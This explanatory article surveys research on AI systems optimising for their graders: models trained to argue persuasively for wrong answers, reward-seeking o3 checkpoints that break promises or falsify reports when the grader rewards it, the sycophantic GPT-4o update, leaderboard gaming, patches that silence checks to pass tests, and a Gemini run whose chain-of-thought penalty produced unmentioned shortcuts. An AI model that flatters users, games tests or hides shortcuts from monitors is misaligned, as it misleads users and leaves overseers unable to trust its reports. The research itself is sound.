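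Under these conditions, the language model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. The only reliable way to raise the score was to write a better argument for a guess. The reward model didn't penalise invented quotations because it couldn't compare them with the passage.

Chandna and colleagues regard these choices as major bugs that the original paper didn't mention. A table in its appendix does show that the reward model's inputs left out the passage, but a reader could easily miss why this matters.

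They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and made three changes:

1. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts.
2. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model.
3. They had the language model write its reasoning before its answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

Accuracy in the new run rose from about 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to 50 percent. An appendix gives the new run's starting accuracy as 36 percent. The training score rose too, so a higher score now went with more correct answers.

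The third change also helped the reward model. Its new instructions distinguished quotations that a program had matched to the passage from unmatched ones, and warned against trusting the unmatched ones. This makes it much harder to gain from inventing quotations, which had been one of the main ways of persuading people.

To separate the effects, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the improvement depended on access to the full text. They also report that "reward hacking", which they define as a rising training score with falling accuracy, had already disappeared. This definition is narrower than the problem in the original study, where approval rose while correctness barely changed, so a model may still become more persuasive while its accuracy stays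 at the level of guessing.

### What the retest leaves open

The retest covered only one of the three original experiments. It also included no human evaluators, so it measured how often the model was right but not how convincing its wrong answers were. About 28 percent of the model's answers were still wrong after training, and evaluators might have found these errors easier or harder to recognise than before.

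The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted depends on accuracy as well as on how convincing the wrong answers are. As a rough calculation, suppose evaluators had accepted 46.7 percent of wrong answers before training and 70.2 percent after, as in the original experiment with the general reward model. With accuracy rising from 49 to 72 percent, that share would have fallen from about 24 to about 20 percent, even though wrong answers had become much more convincing.

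The criticism also applies less strongly to the programs. The code cut off the problem description in 30 to 35 percent of cases and limited the output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, though they did not repeat this experiment.

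The original authors replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They withheld the passage to imitate supervision by people who don't have time to check a long document for every answer. They said that cutting off text is common in widely used training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. They also pointed out that they never instructed the models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception.

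The first point is a good one, because the evaluators had three minutes with a 5,000-token passage that takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. But even a hurried evaluator could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. Chandna and colleagues add that earlier studies that hid the passage from judges gave them other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool for verifying quotations.

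The reply is weaker on the shortened passages. Human judges' limited time doesn't justify withholding evidence from the model. If the model can't find the correct answer, feedback from even a moderately good judge can't make it right more often, so the experiment no longer tests whether training would make the model more persuasive rather than more accurate when both were possible.

The reading experiments show that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when the judge can't check them and the model usually can't find the right answer. The programming experiment shows the same effect in a model that could usually see the whole problem but only had to pass two easy tests. None of these experiments shows that this happens when the model and the judge both have the information they need, and the retest suggests that such training can mostly improve correctness.

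Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has already occurred in systems that learn from users' feedback rather than paid raters' judgements (OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a sycophantic chatbot). They dispute the size of the effect in this study. Fluri also co-wrote a broader criticism of the field. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies describing AI misbehaviour in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

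### Learning to follow the grader

The reading and programming experiments don't show whether the models had learned anything about their grader. Training could have favoured confident arguments and hard-to-read code simply because they scored well. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and adapt its answers to match, so it could satisfy a new grader without further training.

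Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this tendency *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect, because a model that follows its grader and one that does what its developers intend will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, described a way to tell them apart. Their method gives a model false information about what the grader and the developers want, and measures whose wishes it then follows:

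1. The researchers choose a harmless feature of computer code, such as whether Python strings have single or double quotation marks.
2. They use a language model to write thousands of articles, memos and other documents about an imaginary world. In this world, the grader rewards single quotation marks, but OpenAI's leadership wants double ones.
3. They train a copy of the model on these documents. The documents describe only what each party wants, so the model can't simply imitate examples of AI systems obeying the grader.
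4. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
5. They give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare how often each uses single quotation marks.

The difference is the *grader gap*:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants the feature − rate when the grader wants the opposite

If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model tends to follow the leadership instead.

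The opposing preference is essential because when the researchers changed only what one party wanted in early trials, the models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that used single quotation marks might then have been trying to please its users. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whichever answer they expect the testers to approve of.

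Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They came from a training run meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The average grader gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps between pairs of these other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents of any kind. The growth in the grader gap was clear for short Python exercises but mixed for longer programming problems.

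They also tried a feature with more at stake. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could only finish the job by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
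|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the late checkpoint, 87 percent was close to the rate before the researchers trained it on any documents. They found a similar pattern in a task where the model could falsify a regulatory report. The difference was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained it on programming tasks. Its average grader gap for one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the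 original model. For a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap increased only from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on millions of words about an imaginary world may also change the model in ways the researchers didn't intend. The grader in the documents is an automatic program that scores code, so the results aren't direct evidence about training on human preferences. The researchers also didn't test whether the later checkpoints' wrong answers were more convincing.

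When the late checkpoint's documents described a grader that rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91 percent of the time. A developer who tested only that copy after training would probably have concluded the model was honest. A test that a model recognises as another grader is therefore a less independent check than it appears, even if the developers never used it in training.

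## Chat assistants tuned on users' votes

Users of a chat assistant also judge its answers, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by picking the better of two. Developers use these votes to train the next version or to choose which version to release. Users know better than a paid rater what they wanted, but they too can miss a wrong answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. Outsiders can't check their descriptions of the training.

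OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and added newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

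Before the release, the company ran automatic tests on fixed sets of questions (offline evaluations), and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

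The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward signal, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, which its A/B tests also count. The tests' other measures are thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage.

OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, so the company had a specification to test against. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and Sharma and colleagues had published ways of measuring it. Some experts were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". The experts' informal check of face validity had picked up a problem that the measurements missed.

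OpenAI watched the new version for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that it was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It would also treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and publish known limitations with each update.

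OpenAI has reported the release dates, the added signal and the lack of a sycophancy test, but the cause is less certain. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, and several changes went in together, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' votes.

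### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Preference training may be a smaller cause of sycophancy in general than researchers have assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models whose developers had published copies from each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measure whether a model drops a correct answer under pressure, agrees with a user's opinions, or protects a user's self-image when giving advice.

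After *instruction tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92 percent of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The largest increase after instruction tuning came during a later stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, when OLMo 3's score for agreeing with opinions rose 11.7 points.

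These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers used prepared sets of preferences instead of live votes from users. The results therefore don't contradict OpenAI's account, in which one update made an existing model noticeably worse. The new models may also have picked up sycophancy indirectly from human ratings, if some of the example answers came from older chatbots that had learned from such ratings.

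The broadest measurement of sycophancy in models in use today comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). They sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Each message asked for advice on a decision and said which way the user was leaning. A language model counted the arguments for and against that leaning in the replies. Each of the 102 models gave, on average, more arguments for it than against it. There was no significant trend since 2024 toward more or less sycophancy by this measure.

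A chatbot can lean towards the user without giving wrong advice. Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions with and without a chatbot, either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. About 62 percent of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, but people who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

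When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77 percent and the convergence almost disappeared. Users found this version slightly less useful and enjoyable, but the differences were tiny. This is some evidence that users' votes don't always push developers towards more flattery. The result is hard to reconcile with the A/B test of April 2025, unless users liked that update for other reasons or the prompt produced clumsier flattery than the training did.

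Narrower benchmarks give results that depend heavily on how researchers prompt the model. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites one study in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46 percent of their classifications on average, and another in which phrasing a user's message as a question instead of a statement substantially changed the measured sycophancy. The paper also cites the concern that researchers usually rely on an automated judge without comparing its scores with people's. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, found a low average level of sycophancy across 8,830 scores. More sycophantic answers tended to score worse for truthfulness, but the same judge gave both scores at once, so one may have influenced the other.

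### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

Users' votes also influence which models developers release and promote. On LMArena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for one, declare a tie or reject both, and then sees the models' names. The site combines the votes into a leaderboard that companies often mention when they launch a model.

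A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose model A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model B. The rating gap that fits this result is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or about 100 points. If B also wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model C, then A is about 200 points above C. The formula predicts that A would beat C 76 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. With many models, a program finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together.

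*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested this rule on the site's votes and found that the order of the models was robust, but that a single rating per model gave the wrong odds between closely related models, such as two versions of the same model. The formula also doesn't account for whether an answer was right, so a vote for a false answer raises a model's rating as much as a vote for a true one.

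### Correcting for style

In August 2024, the site's organisers asked why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they added features of each answer's style to the formula. The log-odds that A wins then become

β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

where β is a model's strength, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the effect of that difference on votes. The program estimates all the β and γ values together. The features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the difference is

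(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

so 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. The program then rescales each feature to make the effects comparable.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation on this scale, it should win about 56 percent of the time. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. Removing the estimated effects of style changed the ranks of several well-known models:

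| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

LMSYS warns that this analysis is observational. Longer answers may be better, for example when a model works through a problem step by step, so the correction can remove some real quality along with the style. Style control also can't detect errors, so it doesn't correct for votes that favor a short, plain, false answer.

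Tone also affects how users vote. In a later analysis, Arena used a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke.

### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", which reached second place. The model people could download was different, and testers noticed that it didn't perform like the one on LMArena.

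LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequently used emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said it was changing its rules and that Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The earlier rules had not explicitly forbidden customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions.

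With style control, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. The standard version, which LMArena added later, ranked 32nd. Neighbouring models often have similar scores, so the 30-place gap exaggerates the difference between the two versions. Still, style control would probably have lowered the experimental version much further if length and formatting had been its only advantages. Some of its remaining lead may have come from tone and emojis, since it fell again when LMArena controlled for those. It may also have been better at conversation than the standard version.

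It is well documented that Meta tuned a version of its model for human preference and that voters ranked it far above the standard, downloadable version. This doesn't show that the tuned version made more factual mistakes, because nobody in the dispute compared the accuracy of the two. But developers couldn't tell from that ranking how good the downloadable version was, by votes or by any other measure.

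### Choosing the best of many versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

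The highest of several scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a 95 percent interval of about 20 points either way, or a typical error of about 10. With 27 identical copies and errors of that size, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high.

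LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It also said the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the best score benefits from that error.

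LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues write in their summary that testing 10 versions could add about 100 points, but in their main text they write that 20 versions add about 50. Both figures come from a simulation in which, according to LMArena, the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a 100-point lead. For developers that had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena also promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

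New votes remove the luck, but not the effect of choosing whichever version voters like most. LMArena argues that any large gain must come from a real improvement in the model. This is right if "improvement" means winning more votes, but a friendlier version with the same errors would also keep its lead in new votes.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. As the share of data from LMArena rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on a set of the site's prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with fixed correct answers, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. LMArena objected that a language model, rather than people, had done the judging on the site's prompts. Singh and colleagues had chosen that set of prompts because its rankings correlate at 98.6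 percent with the site's, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts. The experiment does show that training can raise a model's preference score without raising its knowledge score.

### How closely votes follow accuracy

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how much accuracy matters to LMArena's users. The researchers used a language model to score the factual accuracy of each answer in 128,317 comparisons from 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 0 to 10. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of that score from the effects of style and of the AI model that wrote the answer.

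Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but mainly when one answer was bad. Other things equal, an average user chose an answer scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 73 percent of the time, but chose a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57 percent of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer won 60 percent of the time. By these estimates, an answer scored 7 that was that much longer would beat a perfect one about 52 percent of the time. About 16 percent of users seemed to give accuracy no weight.

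The accuracy scores are uncertain. A second language model agreed with the first about 81 percent of the time on whether an answer's accuracy was low, medium or high. Random errors in the scores would make users seem to care less about accuracy than they do. The votes were also on answers from older models. As answers improve, more comparisons will be between two good answers, where votes are least informative about accuracy.

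People care about accuracy when they can tell whether an answer is correct. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants learned whether a chatbot's answer had been correct and then rated their willingness to use it again. The average rating was 3.58 after a correct answer and 1.76 after an incorrect one. LMArena does not tell voters which answers are correct. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 conversations, 12 of which had answers with factual claims. Nine of those 12 contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. But another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up.

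The same fact-check found that most of the conversations were not about facts. People asked for recipes, travel ideas or emotional support, or discussed politics and morals. A preference is a valid measure for questions of tone or taste, because the developer wants to know what the user likes, but it should not be read as a measure of correctness. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, explicitly treats the winning answer only as the one that better suited the user. Three experts reviewed 100 of its comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

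Even on matters of taste, an average can hide differences among users. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54 percent of the time, yet 42 percent of users prefer the one without. They calculate that a system choosing among ten models' answers according to each user's tastes would beat the most popular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 percent of the time. The models it chose would have lower benchmark scores on average, 63 compared with 70.

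## Software that passes the tests and is still wrong

Developers can check software automatically instead of asking people whether they like it. A *test suite* is a set of small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with what its developers expect. A friendly tone or a longer answer doesn't change the test results. But a test suite covers only some inputs and some of the developers' expectations, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong, as many did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

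*Automated program repair* is the use of software to fix bugs in other software. Researchers in this field call a change to the code a *patch*. A patch is *plausible* if the program passes all the available tests with it, and *correct* if it fixes the bug without breaking anything else. "Plausible" has a stricter meaning here than in the earlier cases, because a plausible patch has produced the right output at least some of the time.

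### Repairs that deleted code

GenProg, an early repair system, makes changes to a faulty program, favours the versions that pass more tests, and continues until one passes them all. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems:

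| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

More than half of the reported fixes failed the original tests once Qi and colleagues ran those tests properly. Some of the test scripts had ignored the program's output and checked only that it exited with code 0, which normally means "no error". A patch that made the program quit immediately with that code would have passed.

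Most of the remaining patches passed the tests but were wrong. For each of these, the researchers found or wrote a test that exposed the fault. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) counts 16 bugs with plausible but incorrect patches for GenProg, 8 for RSRepair and 24 for AE, which agrees with the table.

GenProg produced 110 plausible patches, often several for the same bug, and 104 of them were equivalent to a single deletion that removed a line or block of code or made the program skip it. Deleting a feature is an easy way to pass a failing test if no other test covers that feature. Some of the patches removed important checks or created new security holes. To see how well deletion alone would work, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that only makes such deletions. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least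 as good a result as the more complicated systems achieved.

In an earlier study, developers could maintain code with GenProg's patches as accurately as code with human-written patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that nothing in the study suggests any of the developers thought GenProg's patches were wrong.

When the researchers corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg, it found no patches. Most of the bugs had initially caused only one test to fail, so the number of passed tests could not show whether a change had brought the program closer to a fix. The correct patches that newer systems found for these bugs also required changes that GenProg could not make. Stricter checks can reject an output with a hidden error, but a system can correct the error only if the necessary change is among those it can try.

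### A patch that silences a check

Language-model agents now write far more sophisticated patches, and the best-known test of them is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a project's code and an *issue*, a description of a bug or missing feature, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests written by the project's developers, at least one of which failed before their own fix. Unlike GenProg, the agent isn't supposed to see these tests while it works. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen the tasks, which led to a 500-task subset called SWE-bench Verified.

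Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy lets a program create a point from two coordinates, and it rejects imaginary ones. The check looks roughly like this:

```python
if any(imaginary_part(c) for c in coordinates):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

Python treats 0 as false and most other values as true. The imaginary part of 1 is 0, so the check should accept it. But when a program turns off SymPy's automatic evaluation, the function that computes the imaginary part returns an unevaluated expression instead of 0. Python treats that expression as true, so SymPy rejected every point, including (1, 2).

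A tool called CodeStory fixed the issue by skipping the check when evaluation is off:

```python
if evaluate:
    if any(imaginary_part(c) for c in coordinates):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

SymPy's developers had instead changed the check so that it asks whether the imaginary part is known not to be zero:

```python
if any(imaginary_part(c).is_zero is False for c in coordinates):
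    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

With evaluation off, the three versions behave as follows:

| Point | Original code | CodeStory's patch | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Rejects (wrong) | Accepts | Accepts |
| (i, 1) | Rejects | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects |

CodeStory's patch passed because the benchmark's tests for this issue did not catch the error in the second row. The patch is the same kind of repair as GenProg's deletions, because it removes the check in exactly the situation where it was faulty.

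### How many passing patches are wrong

Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They came from CodeStory and two other tools that were among the best at the time. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite on the patches, 7.8 percent failed.

The researchers then had a language model write new tests, each meant to pass with either the agent's patch or the developers' fix and fail with the other. They ran each test 20 times with each patch to exclude tests with unstable results. They found a difference in behaviour for 29.6 percent of the patches, and running all the existing tests would have missed most of these.

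A patch can behave differently without being wrong, since an issue may have several good fixes. The researchers therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches that differed. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. The benchmark's issue descriptions often leave out details, which makes it hard to say what a correct patch should do. Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else, as in the SymPy example, and six resolved only part of it.

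From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 percent of passing patches were wrong, which would have inflated the tools' success rates by about 6 percentage points. The estimate includes only patches that were certainly wrong. If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the share would be about 31 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what the developers wanted, though the new tests may also have missed some faults.

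As far as these checks can show, the benchmark ranked the three tools correctly. Their order stayed the same after the full set of tests, and even after removing every patch that behaved differently, though removing those patches cut one tool's lead over another from 7.2 to 2.2 points.

Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI notes that the tests in an open-source project can be too strict for a benchmark, because developers wrote them to check one change rather than every valid solution. An agent's success rate can therefore be too low as well as too high.

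### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Patches that pass the tests also have to satisfy a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into its code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents, all but 31 of which had passed the tests. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing who or what had written each patch.

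Maintainers don't always agree, and these four would have merged only 68 percent of the human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68 percent. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34 percent of the issues, its adjusted score is 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the merge scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

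The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not resolve the issue or broke other code, but they rejected others for being verbose or not following the project's standards. So the result doesn't mean that half were incorrect. Some of the progress between models came from replacing patches that failed the tests with ones that passed but were badly written, though a badly written patch can still do what the issue asks for.

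Noise in the maintainers' decisions probably doesn't explain the result. METR also asked them how close each patch was to one they could merge, and they rated about 85 percent of the human patches as at least 80 percent of the way there. By this standard, the models still scored roughly half what they did on the tests.

The agents were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as human developers normally do. But the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include new tests, and they may have missed some faults because they couldn't run any tests themselves. METR says better prompting could probably solve many of the quality problems, and newer models may already do so.

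METR found some evidence that the gap was growing, with merge scores improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a much larger margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best when released.

METR also had maintainers review the 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. In this sample, failing the tests was much stronger evidence that a patch was bad than passing them was that it was good.

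### A check that rarely missed an error

Some automatic checks are much harder to pass by accident. Companies use mathematical optimisation to decide, for example, how much of each product to make or which supplier to use. Someone translates the problem into equations and code, and a program called a solver finds the best plan. Language models can now do the translation. Benchmarks usually score the translation by comparing the solver's result, such as the lowest possible cost, with a reference answer, without checking the equations.

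In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in October 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, translated 801 problems, and 359 of the results were numerically correct. The researchers compared the equations and code of those 359 with the original problems and found hidden errors in only 4, or 1.1 percent. The 95 percent interval is about 0.3 to 2.8 percent, and they may have missed some errors.

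In each of the four cases, the error happened not to affect the best plan:

- The model left out a requirement to use at least 5 large boxes, but the best plan used 6 anyway.
- It misread a minimum order of 10 chairs from one supplier as 100. The minimum applied only to buyers who also used a second supplier, and the cheapest plan used neither.
- It changed the capacity of some network links that were not on the best route.
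- It reversed the signs for shortages and surpluses, so unmet demand could escape a penalty. The true problem had a plan without any penalties, so the best score was the same.

These mistakes could still matter if someone reused the equations with different data, just as the faulty model of a falling ball gave wrong results over longer distances. For instance, if large boxes became less useful, the first model's solution might include fewer than 5.

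The numerical check probably works well because the best plan depends on many parts of the problem, so most serious mistakes change the answer, but a software test may exercise only a small part of a program. The language model also produced these answers without seeing the reference numbers, whereas a developer who kept adjusting the equations until the result matched would probably end up with more hidden errors.

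Wu and colleagues also built a tool that repairs faulty translations, and in this case an independent check found real repairs. The tool uses rules and a language model to decide whether to accept each change, without using the reference answers. It raised numerical accuracy from 44.8 to 64.9 percent. Specialists compared 330 of the initially wrong translations before and after repair, without knowing which version was which. The share they judged faithful to the problem rose from 2.7 to 51.8 percent.

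### When a penalty reached the model's reasoning

Tests check only the finished program, but many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* may show a plan to take a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the task. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers monitor this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. They also warn that the method misses some cases and could become less useful if developers change how they build models.

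Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Wording about shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26 percent more common during training. They served as an independent check because they came from the solutions rather than the reasoning.

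As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number grew by the same 26 percent:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On these assumptions, the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled. The model still mentioned most shortcuts at the end, so the 61 percent fall in wording probably came partly from its writing less about each one. Someone who looked only at the wording would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

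If a shortcut still earns a high score for the finished task, giving it up would lower the model's score. Training will therefore tend to teach the model to keep using the shortcut and stop mentioning it, since the omission carries no penalty.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which can become more common during training for other reasons.

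Google cites the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Reasoning that developers leave out of the training score can remain a partly independent check on the model's behaviour. Developers can still penalise shortcuts they find in the finished work, or improve the tests so that the shortcuts no longer pass.

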